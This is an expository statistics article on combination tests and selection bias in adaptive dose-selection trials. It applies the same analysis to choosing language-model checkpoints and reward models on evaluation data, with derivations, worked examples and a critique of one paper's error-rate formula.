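# Inverse normal combination tests and adaptive dose selection as a model for checking checkpoint and reward-model selection

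## Choosing on early data and confirming later, in drug trials and in model training

A seamless phase II/III trial combines two studies that drug developers usually run separately: phase II, which looks for a promising dose of a new drug, and phase III, which tests whether that dose works better than the existing treatment. Several doses start alongside a control, and the investigators keep one dose based on early results. The final analysis compares that dose with the control, using patients from before and after the choice. Including the early patients in the final analysis saves time and money, but it also raises the rate of false positives, because the chosen dose may have looked good early partly by luck, and those early results count in the final comparison. The standard correction is a *combination test*, which computes a separate p-value for each part of the trial and merges the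 two by a rule fixed in advance, most often the *inverse normal method*.

Developers of language models make a similar choice. A training run produces many saved copies of a model. They keep the copy that scores best on a short evaluation, then report that the model has improved. The correction used in drug trials might work here too, but that depends on how well the two situations match, and in several respects they match poorly.

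### A trial that picks its dose midway

*Combining Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Designs and Group Sequential Analysis* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cancer trial of this kind. Patients are first randomized in equal numbers to one of two doses of a drug or to a control treatment. The investigators then review the data available, such as how many tumours shrank, how long patients went before the disease progressed, side effects, and drug levels in the blood. They don't formally test survival at this point because too few patients have died. They continue one dose and drop the other. New patients receive either the continuing dose or the control, and the final analysis compares survival between these two groups, including the patients who joined before the dose was chosen.

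An *arm* is one of the options compared with the common control, here a dose. *Stage 1* is the data available up to the choice of dose, and *stage 2* is the fresh data collected after it. Survival data are harder to divide this way because a patient who enrolled early may die long after the choice. Guo and colleagues therefore count the death of any patient who enrolled before the cut-off for dose selection as stage 1 evidence, even if it occurs after the choice. Tumour shrinkage seen before the choice gives some indication of who will live longer, so if the later deaths of early patients counted as stage 2 data, information that guided the choice would affect evidence that is supposed to be independent of it.

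Early patients contribute disproportionately to the final analysis. *Adaptive Phase 2/3 Design with Dose Optimization* (Chen, Huang and Zhang, 2024) describes a hypothetical two-dose trial in which less than 5% of the survival information exists when the investigators pick the dose. By the final analysis, the stage 1 patients supply 20% of it because the trial has followed them longest. Discarding their data makes a trial larger and longer. In a worked example from EFSPI's *Dose-optimization strategies in late development* (2026), a set of webinar slides for pharmaceutical statisticians, a design that pools both stages needs 626 patients and at least 41 months, while one that starts its confirmatory part from zero needs 701 to 776 patients and more than 59 months.

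Dose selection became prominent in oncology through *Project Optimus*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) initiative that Clinical Leader (2024), a trade publication, dates to 2021. Higher doses of older chemotherapy generally had a stronger effect, so developers raised the dose in small groups of patients until the side effects became intolerable, then took a dose at or near that limit into later trials. Many newer drugs act on a specific molecular pathway. According to FDA's final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), a lower dose of such a drug may work about as well with fewer side effects, and patients may have to live with those side effects for years. The guidance recommends randomized comparisons of several doses. If a trial meant to support approval includes several doses and a control, the guidance calls for strong control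 of false positives that accounts for any interim look after which a weaker arm is dropped. Chen and colleagues write that developers still more often run the dose comparison and the confirmatory trial one after the other, and that the sample size required by the usual correction is a major concern.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and normal scores

Let $\mu_k$ be the average outcome in arm $k$, $\mu_0$ the average under the control, and $\theta_k = \mu_k - \mu_0$ the difference. *Seamless phase II/III clinical trials using early outcomes* (Friede, Stallard and Parsons, 2019) uses this notation for trials of this type. The *null hypothesis* for arm $k$ is that the arm is no better than the control, or $\theta_k \le 0$. Rejecting it means declaring an improvement.

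A *one-sided p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as favourable to the arm as the observed one if the arm and control were equally good. It is one-sided because only results in the arm's favour count as evidence. Trials commonly reject the null hypothesis when this p-value is below 0.025. A *type I error*, or false positive, means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true.

A trial with several arms has several chances to make that mistake. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of hypotheses. If two null hypotheses are both true and a trial tests each independently at 2.5%, the family-wise rate is $1 - 0.975^2$, or about 4.9%. "Strong" control means that the rate stays within its limit whichever null hypotheses are true, not only when all of them are.

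A *normal score* is a p-value converted to another scale by $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.10 becomes 1.28, and 0.025 becomes 1.96, so stronger evidence gives a larger score. The inverse normal method uses this scale because a weighted sum of independent normal scores is also normal.

### The same outline in a training run

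A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs, each with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints to choose from. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst, so choosing among them seems worthwhile.

*PragReST* (2026), a project on teaching models to understand implied meaning, describes in detail how it chose among checkpoints. The selection set, the items used to decide which checkpoint to keep, came from a new run of the process that had generated the training questions, with any question that also appeared in training removed. The project scored every checkpoint of a model on these same items and kept the one with the highest accuracy. It then reported results on four other benchmarks that shared no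 items with the selection set. This is like a drug trial that uses its early patients only to choose a dose and excludes their data from the evidence that the dose works.

The candidate may also be a *reward model*, a model trained to score outputs, whose scores help to train or filter another model. Reward models come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually fitted to pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians with the same title, give the standard model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)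 - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Only differences in reward affect the fit, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

A reward model can also be used without further training, in *best-of-N sampling*, where the language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, found that a high score on the benchmark is a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, but is necessary but not sufficient for good performance in RLHF training. The paper advises developers to copy the winning model's training recipe into their own setup instead of taking the winning checkpoint.

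| In the trial | In model training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Candidate checkpoint or reward model | Well for a checkpoint; **doubtful** for a reward model, which acts only through another model |
| Control | Incumbent model | Well, if the incumbent did not win its own place on the same items |
| Patient | Evaluation item | **Doubtful**: every model can answer the same item |
| Early response | Short evaluation | Well for a checkpoint; **doubtful** for a reward model meant for RLHF |
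| Survival | Held-out behaviour | **Doubtful**: there is no single agreed outcome and no follow-up period |

Each patient in a trial takes one dose, so the arms contain different people, whereas models can all answer the same questions. A hard question can lower all their scores at once, and comparing models question by question cancels that shared difficulty. In simulations in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026), the number of questions needed to identify the top three of twelve models fell from 2,138 to 480 as the correlation between the models' scores rose from 0 to 0.9. However, formulas built for separate groups of patients have to be changed before they can be used on these shared questions. Questions can also be less independent than they look. The 305 grade-school mathematics examples that Chang and colleagues used for selection came from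 only 244 original questions.

Held-out behaviour, meaning how the chosen model acts on items not used to train or choose it, is less precisely defined than survival. A trial protocol specifies death as the outcome in advance, whereas a developer can measure held-out behaviour in many ways and may settle on one late. Early patients also keep providing new survival data for years after the choice, while an evaluation item gives its whole result at once. Selection items can therefore support the final claim only if the short evaluation already measured the behaviour that the claim is about. A checkpoint scored on the kind of question the claim covers may meet that condition, but a reward model scored on preference pairs and then used to train another model almost certainly does not.

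### Three questions about the winner

The combination test checks whether the chosen candidate is better than the incumbent, with the null hypothesis $\theta_k \le 0$ for the chosen arm. If both doses beat the control and the investigators kept the weaker one, declaring an improvement is still correct. The result can depend heavily on the comparator, though. With their full selection sets, Chang and colleagues found that picking the checkpoint with the most accurate answers beat picking by validation loss, the usual statistical measure of fit, by 0.71 points on independent test items. Compared with simply keeping the last checkpoint, the gain was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. A developer would therefore report an improvement if the control were selection by validation loss, but not if it were the last checkpoint.

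Friede and colleagues warn that when samples are small relative to the differences between treatments, a trial that keeps only the early leader has a rather high risk of keeping the wrong arm. Identifying the best candidate can take far more data than showing that a candidate beats a control. In another of Kuang and Xia's simulations, finding the top three of ten models took 716 model answers on average when third and fourth place were 12 points of accuracy apart, and 26,156 when they were 1.5 points apart. If third and fourth place are exactly tied, no procedure with a valid error guarantee is certain to finish. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are often nearly tied, in which case it hardly matters which is best.

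*Does the measured gain persist on new items?* A test can correctly detect a gain even when the measured gain is much too large. Chang and colleagues split their evaluation items in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other. Selection also inflates scores on public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that it adds 0.9 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The combination test controls how often one declares an improvement, but it doesn't correct the bias in the improvement's estimated size.

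### Earlier work on chosen models

Several groups have already applied parts of these methods to machine learning. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) propose using group sequential tests from clinical trials, which allow repeated looks at accumulating data without extra false positives, to screen checkpoints, among other uses. They do not address the correction for comparing many models at once. Westphal and Brannath developed such a correction for prediction models. They carried several promising models into the final evaluation instead of one, adjusted for the number of models, and gained statistical power, as *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) reports. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) builds on that work with a lower confidence bound for the selected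 model's performance. Kuang and Xia describe an earlier method, RankCS, that ranks models by *closed testing*, which rejects a hypothesis only if every joint hypothesis containing it is also rejected.

The closest related work is probably *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chen and Li take the checkpoint that scored highest on a panel of items, train it further, and use the same panel to test whether the update is an improvement. They count the items that the update repairs and the items that it breaks, then test whether repairs outnumber breakages by more than chance would produce if the two were equally likely. They prove that the false-positive rate stays within its limit, provided the developer fixed the update recipe before seeing the panel scores.

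That result does not carry over to dose selection, where selection inflates the candidate's score rather than the control's. In Chen and Li's problem, the control's inflated score makes the update look worse than it is, which is a safe error. When a developer picks the best of several new checkpoints and compares it with an old incumbent, the new checkpoint's inflated score makes false positives more likely.

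Applying a closed inverse normal test to checkpoints or reward models is an analogy with drug trials. Nobody seems to have published such an application, but the literature is large and an example could easily exist under another name, so we don't claim to be the first.

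## How much the choice raises the false-positive rate

Suppose two doses have exactly the same effect as the control, and all groups are of equal size. After choosing a dose, the investigators pool its patients from both stages and run the test they would use in a trial with only one dose. They declare an improvement if the normal score exceeds $c = 1.96$. With a single dose, this would happen in 2.5% of trials. With two doses, it usually happens more often. The excess depends on how much of the final evidence comes from stage 1 and how often the investigators keep the dose that did better in that stage by chance.

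### Two doses and a shared control

Let $Y_{11}$ and $Y_{12}$ be the normal scores comparing dose 1 and dose 2 with the control on the final outcome for the stage 1 patients, and let $Y_2$ be the score from the stage 2 patients. All three are standard normal when the doses have no effect. $Y_{11}$ and $Y_{12}$ have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a control group, which contributes half the variance in each comparison. $Y_2$ is independent of both because it comes from different patients.

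The *information fraction* $s$ is the share of the final analysis's statistical information that comes from stage 1. The pooled score for dose $j$ is approximately

$$T_j = \sqrt{s}\,Y_{1j} + \sqrt{1-s}\,Y_2 .$$

The investigators calculate only one of these scores, since they drop the other dose. The other is the score the dropped dose would have had with the same random variation in stage 2. Because $T_1$ and $T_2$ share all of stage 2 and half of stage 1, their correlation is $s/2 + (1-s) = 1 - s/2$.

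If the investigators always kept the dose whose stage 1 patients turned out luckier on the final outcome, the test would use the larger of $T_1$ and $T_2$. A false positive would then occur whenever either score exceeded $c$. If they always kept the unluckier dose, both scores would have to exceed $c$. The *probability of picking the winner*, $w$, is the chance that they keep the luckier one. "Winner" is a slightly misleading word here, since the two doses are equal and the winner is only ahead by chance. Chen and colleagues weight the two cases by $w$:

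$$\text{error} = w\,[1 - \Phi_2(c, c;\, 1 - s/2)] + (1-w)\,\Phi_2(-c, -c;\, 1 - s/2).$$

Here $\Phi_2(a, b; r)$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $r$ fall below $a$ and $b$. The bracket is the probability that at least one score exceeds $c$. The last term is the probability that both do, which by symmetry equals the probability that both fall below $-c$.

With $s = 0.2$, the value in Chen and colleagues' hypothetical trial, the correlation between the pooled scores is 0.9. Both scores exceed 1.96 in about 1.5% of trials, so at least one does in $2.5 + 2.5 - 1.5 = 3.5\%$. The error rate is therefore 3.5% at $w = 1$, 2.8% at $w = 0.65$ and 2.5% at $w = 0.5$, and each increase of 0.1 in $w$ adds about 0.2 percentage points. At $w = 0.5$ the choice is a coin toss with respect to the final outcome, so pooling does not raise the error rate, whatever the value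 of $s$.

If all the evidence comes from stage 1 and the investigators always pick the winner ($s = 1$ and $w = 1$), the false-positive rate is 4.5%. This is a little below the 4.9% for two independent tests because the two comparisons share a control, so their false positives tend to occur together.

The value at $w = 1$ is also an upper bound, because the chosen dose's pooled score cannot exceed the larger of $T_1$ and $T_2$, however the investigators choose. With two equal doses and $s = 0.2$, choosing a dose cannot raise the error rate above 3.5%, as long as the stage 2 data are independent of the choice and nothing else about the trial changes.

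This holds only if $s$ is the 20% that the stage 1 patients eventually supply, not the 5% or less available when the investigators choose. Entering 5% in the formula would give a ceiling of 3.0%, which is too low because the early tumour responses also help predict later deaths. *Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short‐term endpoint information* (Stallard, Kunz and colleagues, 2015) shows that using such early information can raise the family-wise error rate of earlier group sequential methods if the investigators did not fix their selection rule in advance.

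### How often investigators pick the winner

The investigators can't see which dose will be luckier on survival. They see a short measure, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Let $D = Y_{11} - Y_{12}$ be the chance difference between the doses on the final measure, and let $X$ be the chance difference on the short one, scaled to have variance 1. Call the correlation between them $\rho$. If the short measure alone decides, the investigators pick the winner whenever $X$ and $D$ have the same sign, and for two normal variables the probability of that is

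$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

As the correlation increases from 0 to 1, $w$ rises slowly from 0.5 to 1. A correlation of 0.3 gives only $w = 0.6$.

Real dose selection also considers side effects. Chen and colleagues analyze two rules for choosing between a lower and a higher dose. Under the first, investigators keep the lower dose only if its response rate is not too far below the higher dose's and its rate of severe side effects is at least 5 percentage points lower. Under the second, they keep the higher dose only if its response rate is sufficiently higher and its rate of severe side effects is at most 5 points higher. Chen and colleagues vary the margin on the response rate from 0 to 20 points, and assume 40 patients per group and average rates of 20% for both response and severe side effects.

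It also assumes a correlation of 0.3 between response and survival, 0.5 between response and severe side effects, and −0.1 to −0.5 between severe side effects and survival. Under these assumptions, $w$ lies between about 50% and 65%. Under the second rule, $w$ drops to about 50% once the required advantage in response exceeds 10 points, because the investigators then give up a lot of early efficacy for a modest gain in safety.

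The 50–65% range therefore comes from assumed correlations, not from frequencies measured in past trials. The correlations could be higher, and $w$ can also fall below 50%. Chen and colleagues point out that some side effects predict benefit, such as skin rash in lung cancer patients on one class of targeted drug. If patients with more side effects live longer, choosing the dose with fewer side effects tends to select the less effective dose. Pooling then lowers the error rate when both doses are equal, but Chen and colleagues treat any $w$ below 0.5 as 0.5, so the developer can't use a more lenient threshold.

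### Estimating the correlation

The relevant correlation is the one among patients, which measures whether people whose tumours shrink tend to live longer than people whose tumours don't. The correlation across trials measures whether drugs that shrink more tumours also extend survival more, and it can be very different. Chen and colleagues use the patient-level correlation because the chance differences in the formula arise when one group happens to receive patients who would do well, and they warn against confusing the two correlations.

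They suggest estimating it from an earlier trial of a similar drug by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing patients from the trial at random with replacement, recalculating the treatment's effect on both measures, repeating this many times, and correlating the two sets of effects. If only published subgroup results are available, they offer a cruder method that uses differences between subgroups, such as men and women. Applied to EV-302, a trial in advanced urothelial cancer, this gives a correlation of 0.32 between response and survival, close to their assumed 0.3. They present it as a starting point for similarly designed trials.

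Guo and colleagues are less confident that anyone can know the correlation in advance. They consider it difficult to account for when designing a trial, and prefer a test that doesn't need it. *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* (Ratta, Skanji and colleagues, 2026) treats the correlations as fixed, known values, usually taken from historical data or clinical consensus. Estimating them from the trial would make the threshold depend on the data, and the paper's proof of error control does not cover that case.

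A more cautious option is to bound the correlation. *Multiplicity Control on Drop-the-Losers Designs* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes software that calculates a theoretical upper bound from the response rate and how much better responders fare than non-responders. The user enters a plausible range for each, and the software returns the strictest significance level that any combination of values requires. When $w$ can't be estimated, Chen and Huang advise setting it to 1, the ceiling described above, in *Adjustment for Inconsistency in Adaptive Phase 2/3 Designs with Dose Optimization* (2025).

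### A flaw in the formula

Chen and colleagues' formula is exact at $w = 1$. For $w$ between 0.5 and 1, it slightly underestimates the false-positive rate when the choice is based on a short-term measure, because it assumes that the chance of picking the winner doesn't depend on how far ahead the winner is.

The investigators are more likely to pick the luckier dose when the gap $D$ between the two doses is large. With $\rho = 0.3$, they pick it about 60% of the time overall, but 53% of the time when $D$ is a quarter of a standard deviation and 74% when it is two standard deviations. Large gaps are therefore overrepresented among the cases where they pick the luckier dose, and those cases are the most likely to produce a false positive. When they pick the other dose, the gap tends to be small, so their choice does little to lower the score.

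A direct calculation avoids the problem. The doses are interchangeable, so the error rate is twice the probability that the investigators choose dose 1 and its pooled score exceeds $c$. They choose dose 1 when $X > 0$. The correlation between $D$ and $Y_{11}$ is 1/2, so the correlation between $X$ and $Y_{11}$ is $\rho/2$, and stage 1 enters the pooled score with weight $\sqrt{s}$. The correlation between $X$ and $T_1$ is therefore $\rho\sqrt{s}/2$, which gives

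$$\text{error} = 2\,\Phi_2(-c,\, 0;\, \rho\sqrt{s}/2).$$

A similar square root appears in *Two Stage Designs for Phase III Clinical Trials*, which gives the correlation between a first-stage surrogate and the final test statistic as $\rho$ times the square root of the information fraction. The table compares the two calculations at a nominal 2.5% level.

| $\rho$ | $w$ | Chen and colleagues' formula, $s = 0.2$ | Direct result, $s = 0.2$ | Direct result, $s = 1$ |
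|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

At $s = 0.2$, the discrepancy is at most about 0.2 percentage points, but it can be a sizable share of the inflation. At $\rho = 0.3$, the formula accounts for slightly less than two thirds of the excess over 2.5%.

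The derivation in the paper's Appendix B doesn't cover this. It starts correctly, with the probability of a false positive given that the investigators picked the winner. In the next line, Chen and colleagues replace this with the probability that the larger score exceeds the threshold, whether or not the investigators picked the winner, and multiply by $w$. They don't explain why the two probabilities should be equal, and in general they aren't. Chen and Huang repeat the step in their follow-up.

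The same appendix contains a smaller error in the correlation between the two comparisons. For trials that put $r$ patients on each dose for every control patient, it gives $1/(1+r)$, but the correct value is $r/(1+r)$. The two formulas agree when the groups are the same size, so the figures above don't change. With two patients per dose for each control patient, the appendix would use 1/3 instead of 2/3 and err on the safe side by overstating the inflation for any $w$ above 0.5.

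Chen and colleagues aim to show that developers control error more strictly than they need to. They calculate that if $w$ is at most 65%, a pooled test can use a significance level above 2.2% and still keep the overall error rate at 2.5%. If one short measure decides the choice and $w$ is 65%, the direct calculation gives a level of about 2.1%. Assuming $w = 1$ would require about 1.75%, so most of the increase in the permitted level remains despite the flaw, provided the assumed correlations are right.

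The correction needs no new data, even when side effects also influence the choice. Chen and colleagues calculate $w$ from a normal distribution in three variables: the differences between doses in response, side effects and survival. Replacing the difference in survival with the chosen dose's pooled score, and finding the probability that this score exceeds $c$, gives the error rate without calculating $w$.

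### The same calculation for checkpoints

In checkpoint selection, the two arms are checkpoints, the control is an incumbent model, and evaluation items take the place of patients. $X$ is the chance difference between the checkpoints on the evaluation that decides which to keep. $D$ is their chance difference on the measure used for the final claim, over the same stage 1 items. The figures in this part are calculated from the formulas above, not measured in evaluations.

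If the developer chooses and tests on the same answers to the same items with the same grader, $X$ and $D$ are the same number and $\rho = 1$. The error rate is 4.5% if the selection items are the only evidence, and 3.5% if they make up a fifth of the evidence. The argument for a lower $w$ is plausible for tumour shrinkage and survival, where the uncertain link between the early and later measures reduces the effect of selection, but it fails here because there is no such link.

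With ten checkpoints instead of two, the figures rise to about 14% and 6.4%. These figures assume that the checkpoints' leads over the incumbent have a correlation of 0.5, as with the two doses. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run probably answer most items the same way, so their leads are more correlated and choosing the best one raises the error rate less. If the correlation is 0.9 and the selection items are the only evidence, the error rate is 3.5% for two checkpoints and 6.4% for ten.

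At the other extreme, $\rho$ is near zero when a developer chooses a checkpoint on one set of items with one grader and tests it on unrelated items with an independent grader. The chosen checkpoint's good luck does not carry over to the test, so the choice does not inflate the false-positive rate.

Many evaluations fall between these cases. A developer might choose with a cheap automatic grader and then have people grade the same answers. Here the relevant $\rho$ is an item-level correlation, the counterpart of the patient-level one: on items where the cheap grader favours checkpoint A over checkpoint B, do the human graders favour A too? A correlation of 0.6 gives an error rate of 3.8% at $s = 1$ and 3.1% at $s = 0.2$. (Whether candidates with higher benchmark scores also give better results after training is a separate question, about correlation across candidates, and it matters for choosing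 reward models.)

This correlation should be much easier to estimate than its medical counterpart. Both graders can score the same answers from both checkpoints, and the developer can correlate the two graders' item-by-item differences between checkpoints immediately, without waiting years for survival data. If several items come from one original question, as some did in Chang and colleagues' selection set, the developer should bootstrap whole groups of related items rather than single ones.

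Two shortcuts seem to make the test scores independent of the selection scores but may not. One is to generate new answers to the old items. This removes the luck of a particular answer, but a checkpoint that happens to suit those items will probably suit them again, so $\rho$ falls without reaching zero. The other is to collect new items but keep the old grader. If the grader overrates long answers and one checkpoint writes longer ones, that checkpoint benefits in both selection and testing, and adding items won't average this out. The advantage would count as an improvement in the test, which it is on the grader's scale, though perhaps not in the quality the developer cares about.

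### Changing the plan after looking

Everything so far assumes that the investigators fixed the sample size in advance and that the early data influenced only the choice of arm. Heritier, Lloyd and Lô, in *Accurate p-values for adaptive designs with binary endpoints*, treat changes to the design as a separate source of false positives. Such changes can cause false positives even when there is only one arm and therefore no selection.

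*Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials* (Robertson and Wason, 2019) reports a simulation of trials with 60 control patients and 60 patients divided between two treatments. Treatment 1 had no effect, and treatment 2 improved the outcome by one standard deviation. After five patients had received each treatment, every new patient went to treatment 1 until its average result rose above 0.5 standard deviations, then to treatment 2. An ordinary test at a nominal 5% level wrongly declared treatment 1 effective in 10.4% of 100,000 simulated trials.

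The rule keeps sampling treatment 1 while its results look poor, which gives them a chance to improve, and stops as soon as they look good, before they can fall back. Robertson and Wason designed the rule to raise the false-positive rate and say that nobody would use it in practice. In their simulations of a more realistic rule, which gradually sent more patients to the treatment that seemed better, the false-positive rate of the same ordinary tests stayed below 5%. They also found that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of treatments, does not reliably fix the problem. With the first rule and two useless treatments, the error rate was still 7.0% after the correction.

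Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*, calculated the maximum false-positive rate when investigators see the stage 1 results and then choose whichever stage 2 sample size makes a false positive most likely. With one treatment and a nominal rate of 2.5%, the actual rate reaches 6.2% if the treatment and control groups must grow equally, and 10.6% if they can grow by different amounts. If the investigators also keep the better of two treatments, these rates rise to 8.9% and 14.7%, whereas selection alone could not raise the rate above 4.5%.

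These are worst cases that no real trial would reach, since some require an infinite second stage. Graf and colleagues found essentially no inflation under modest limits, when stage 2 is at least as large as stage 1, both groups grow equally, and the test uses Dunnett's correction, a stricter threshold that allows for several treatments sharing a control. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size* cites a proof that increasing the sample does not inflate the error rate when interim results are promising, meaning that the trial would have at least a 50% chance of success if the effect seen so far were real. It also derives a less strict condition.

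Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, showed that investigators who adjust the sample size without knowing who received which treatment can still inflate the false-positive rate if the treatment affects a second measure that they can see. The maximum inflation grows with the treatment's effect on that measure and with the measure's correlation with the primary outcome.

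For developers, changes to the sample size may be the larger risk of the two, because adding 500 items to an evaluation may take only an afternoon, while extending a trial takes money, time and new patients. When every model answers the same items, all the groups grow by the same number, so the closer guide is Graf and colleagues' lower figures of 6.2% with one candidate and 8.9% with the better of two. A developer who stops adding items as soon as the new checkpoint is significantly ahead has the same problem as the investigators in Robertson and Wason's simulation, and no value of $w$ corrects for it.

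## Building the inverse normal combination test

In the inverse normal combination test, the investigators calculate a separate p-value from each stage, then combine the two using a rule they wrote down before the trial began. Unlike a pooled test, it keeps the false-positive rate at 2.5% without requiring them to know how often they pick the winner or to assume that they always do.

Bauer and Köhne brought combination tests into clinical trials in *Evaluation of experiments with adaptive interim analyses* (1994). They multiplied the two p-values, a method Fisher had published in 1932 for combining separate experiments. Lehmacher and Wassmer (1999) converted the p-values to normal scores and summed them. In *Optimizing the data combination rule for seamless phase II/III clinical trials* (2014), Hampson and Jennison trace this rule to a 1954 handbook of social psychology. Bretz and colleagues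 (2006) described how to use combination tests with closed testing in trials that drop treatments midway.

### The procedure

With two doses there are three null hypotheses: $H_1$, that dose 1 is no better than the control; $H_2$, the same for dose 2; and the joint hypothesis $H_{12}$, that neither dose is better.

1. Before the trial, the investigators write down the hypotheses, the significance level (here 0.025), the method for testing the joint hypothesis, and two positive weights with $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$. They usually set $w_1^2$ to the share of the final information that they expect from stage 1. Despite the notation, these weights have nothing to do with $w$, the probability of picking the winner.
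2. From the stage 1 data they calculate a p-value for each of the three hypotheses. The one for $H_{12}$ has to allow for two chances of a lucky result. The Bonferroni method doubles the smaller of the two individual p-values. Dunnett's method gives the exact probability that the better of two useless doses would score at least as high as the better dose did. It uses the correlation of 0.5 that comes from the shared control, so $p = 1 - \Phi_2(z, z; 0.5)$, where $z$ is the higher score.
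3. They choose a dose.
4. They compare the chosen dose with the control using only the patients who joined after the choice. The resulting p-value serves as the stage 2 p-value for the chosen dose's own hypothesis and for $H_{12}$, since no other dose is left in the trial.
5. For each of these two hypotheses, they combine the stage 1 p-value $p_1$ with the stage 2 p-value $p_2$:

$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(w_1\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_1) + w_2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_2)\right).$$

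6. They apply closed testing, and declare the chosen dose better only if both combined p-values are at most 0.025.

With more doses, the chosen dose belongs to more joint hypotheses, and the investigators must reject all of them. Including the dose's own hypothesis, they must reject 4 hypotheses with three doses and 512 with ten. The tests of these hypotheses all use the same stage 2 p-value.

### A worked example

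Suppose the two stages get equal weight, so $w_1 = w_2 = 0.707$. In stage 1, dose 1 has a normal score of 2.0 and dose 2 has 1.1. The investigators choose dose 1, and it scores 1.5 in stage 2.

| Null hypothesis | Stage 1 p-value | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Combined score | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 1 is no better than the control | 0.023 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.47 | 0.0067 |
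| Neither dose is better than the control | 0.041 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 2.29 | 0.011 |

Both combined p-values are below 0.025, so the investigators declare dose 1 better. The stage 2 data alone would give a p-value of 0.067, which is above that threshold.

If the stages are also of equal size, the first row is the ordinary pooled test. Only the second row corrects for choosing a dose, and here the correction raises the p-value from 0.0067 to 0.011. Bonferroni would give 0.012, and Fisher's multiplication rule with Dunnett's p-value would give 0.019.

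Suppose the investigators had instead chosen dose 2, perhaps for its milder side effects, and it had also scored 1.5 in stage 2. The joint hypothesis would again have a p-value of 0.011, because the joint stage 1 p-value doesn't depend on which dose they keep. But dose 2's own hypothesis would have a combined p-value of 0.033, so they could not declare an improvement.

### Why the error rate holds

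The proof requires one condition, which is that when the null hypothesis is true, the stage 2 p-value must be no smaller than uniform in distribution, given everything seen in stage 1. That is, $P(p_2 \le u \mid \text{stage 1}) \le u$ for every $u$ between 0 and 1. Friede and colleagues note that independent p-values satisfy this. Burnett and Jennison (2020), in *Adaptive enrichment trials*, explain that p-values from new patients also satisfy it because, whatever happened in stage 1, comparing a useless dose with the control in those patients gives a uniform p-value, and a harmful dose tends to give a larger one.

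We start with a single true hypothesis and hold the stage 1 score fixed at $z_1$. The combined score exceeds $c = 1.96$ only if the stage 2 score exceeds $(c - w_1 z_1)/w_2$. The condition limits the probability of this to at most $1 - \Phi((c - w_1 z_1)/w_2)$.

We next average over the possible values of $z_1$. Under the null hypothesis, the stage 1 score is standard normal or tends to be lower. Since the bound rises with $z_1$, its average is highest when the score is exactly standard normal. The combined score then has the same distribution as $w_1 N_1 + w_2 N_2$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard normal variables. This sum is also standard normal because $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$, so it exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials.

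The argument also covers the joint hypothesis. If neither dose works, whichever one the investigators keep is ineffective, so its stage 2 p-value meets the condition.

Closed testing extends the result to the family-wise error rate. If some doses are useless, the joint hypothesis that none of those doses works is true, so its test rejects it in at most 2.5% of trials. The investigators must reject that hypothesis before they can declare any of those doses better, so they make at least one false declaration in at most 2.5% of trials.

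There seems to be a gap here, because the investigators may have chosen the dose for its good results, so its stage 1 p-value is not uniform. Guo and colleagues deal with this in their proof by testing a fixed dose, such as dose 1, instead of "the selected dose". If dose 1 is useless, its stage 1 p-value is uniform over all repetitions of the trial. When the investigators keep dose 2, they can't declare dose 1 better, which only lowers dose 1's false-positive rate. The 2.5% is therefore an average over all repetitions, and the rate can be higher among those where the investigators keep dose 1.

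### What the investigators may change

The proof holds however the investigators choose. They can weigh tumour responses against side effects, consider the cost of manufacturing, or follow a hunch. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020), a reporting guideline for adaptive trials, calls a decision rule *binding* if the investigators must follow it to control the false-positive rate, and *non-binding* if they can overrule it without losing that control. In a closed combination test, the selection rule is non-binding. Friede and colleagues still recommend writing one down, because the investigators need it to calculate the trial's power and sample size.

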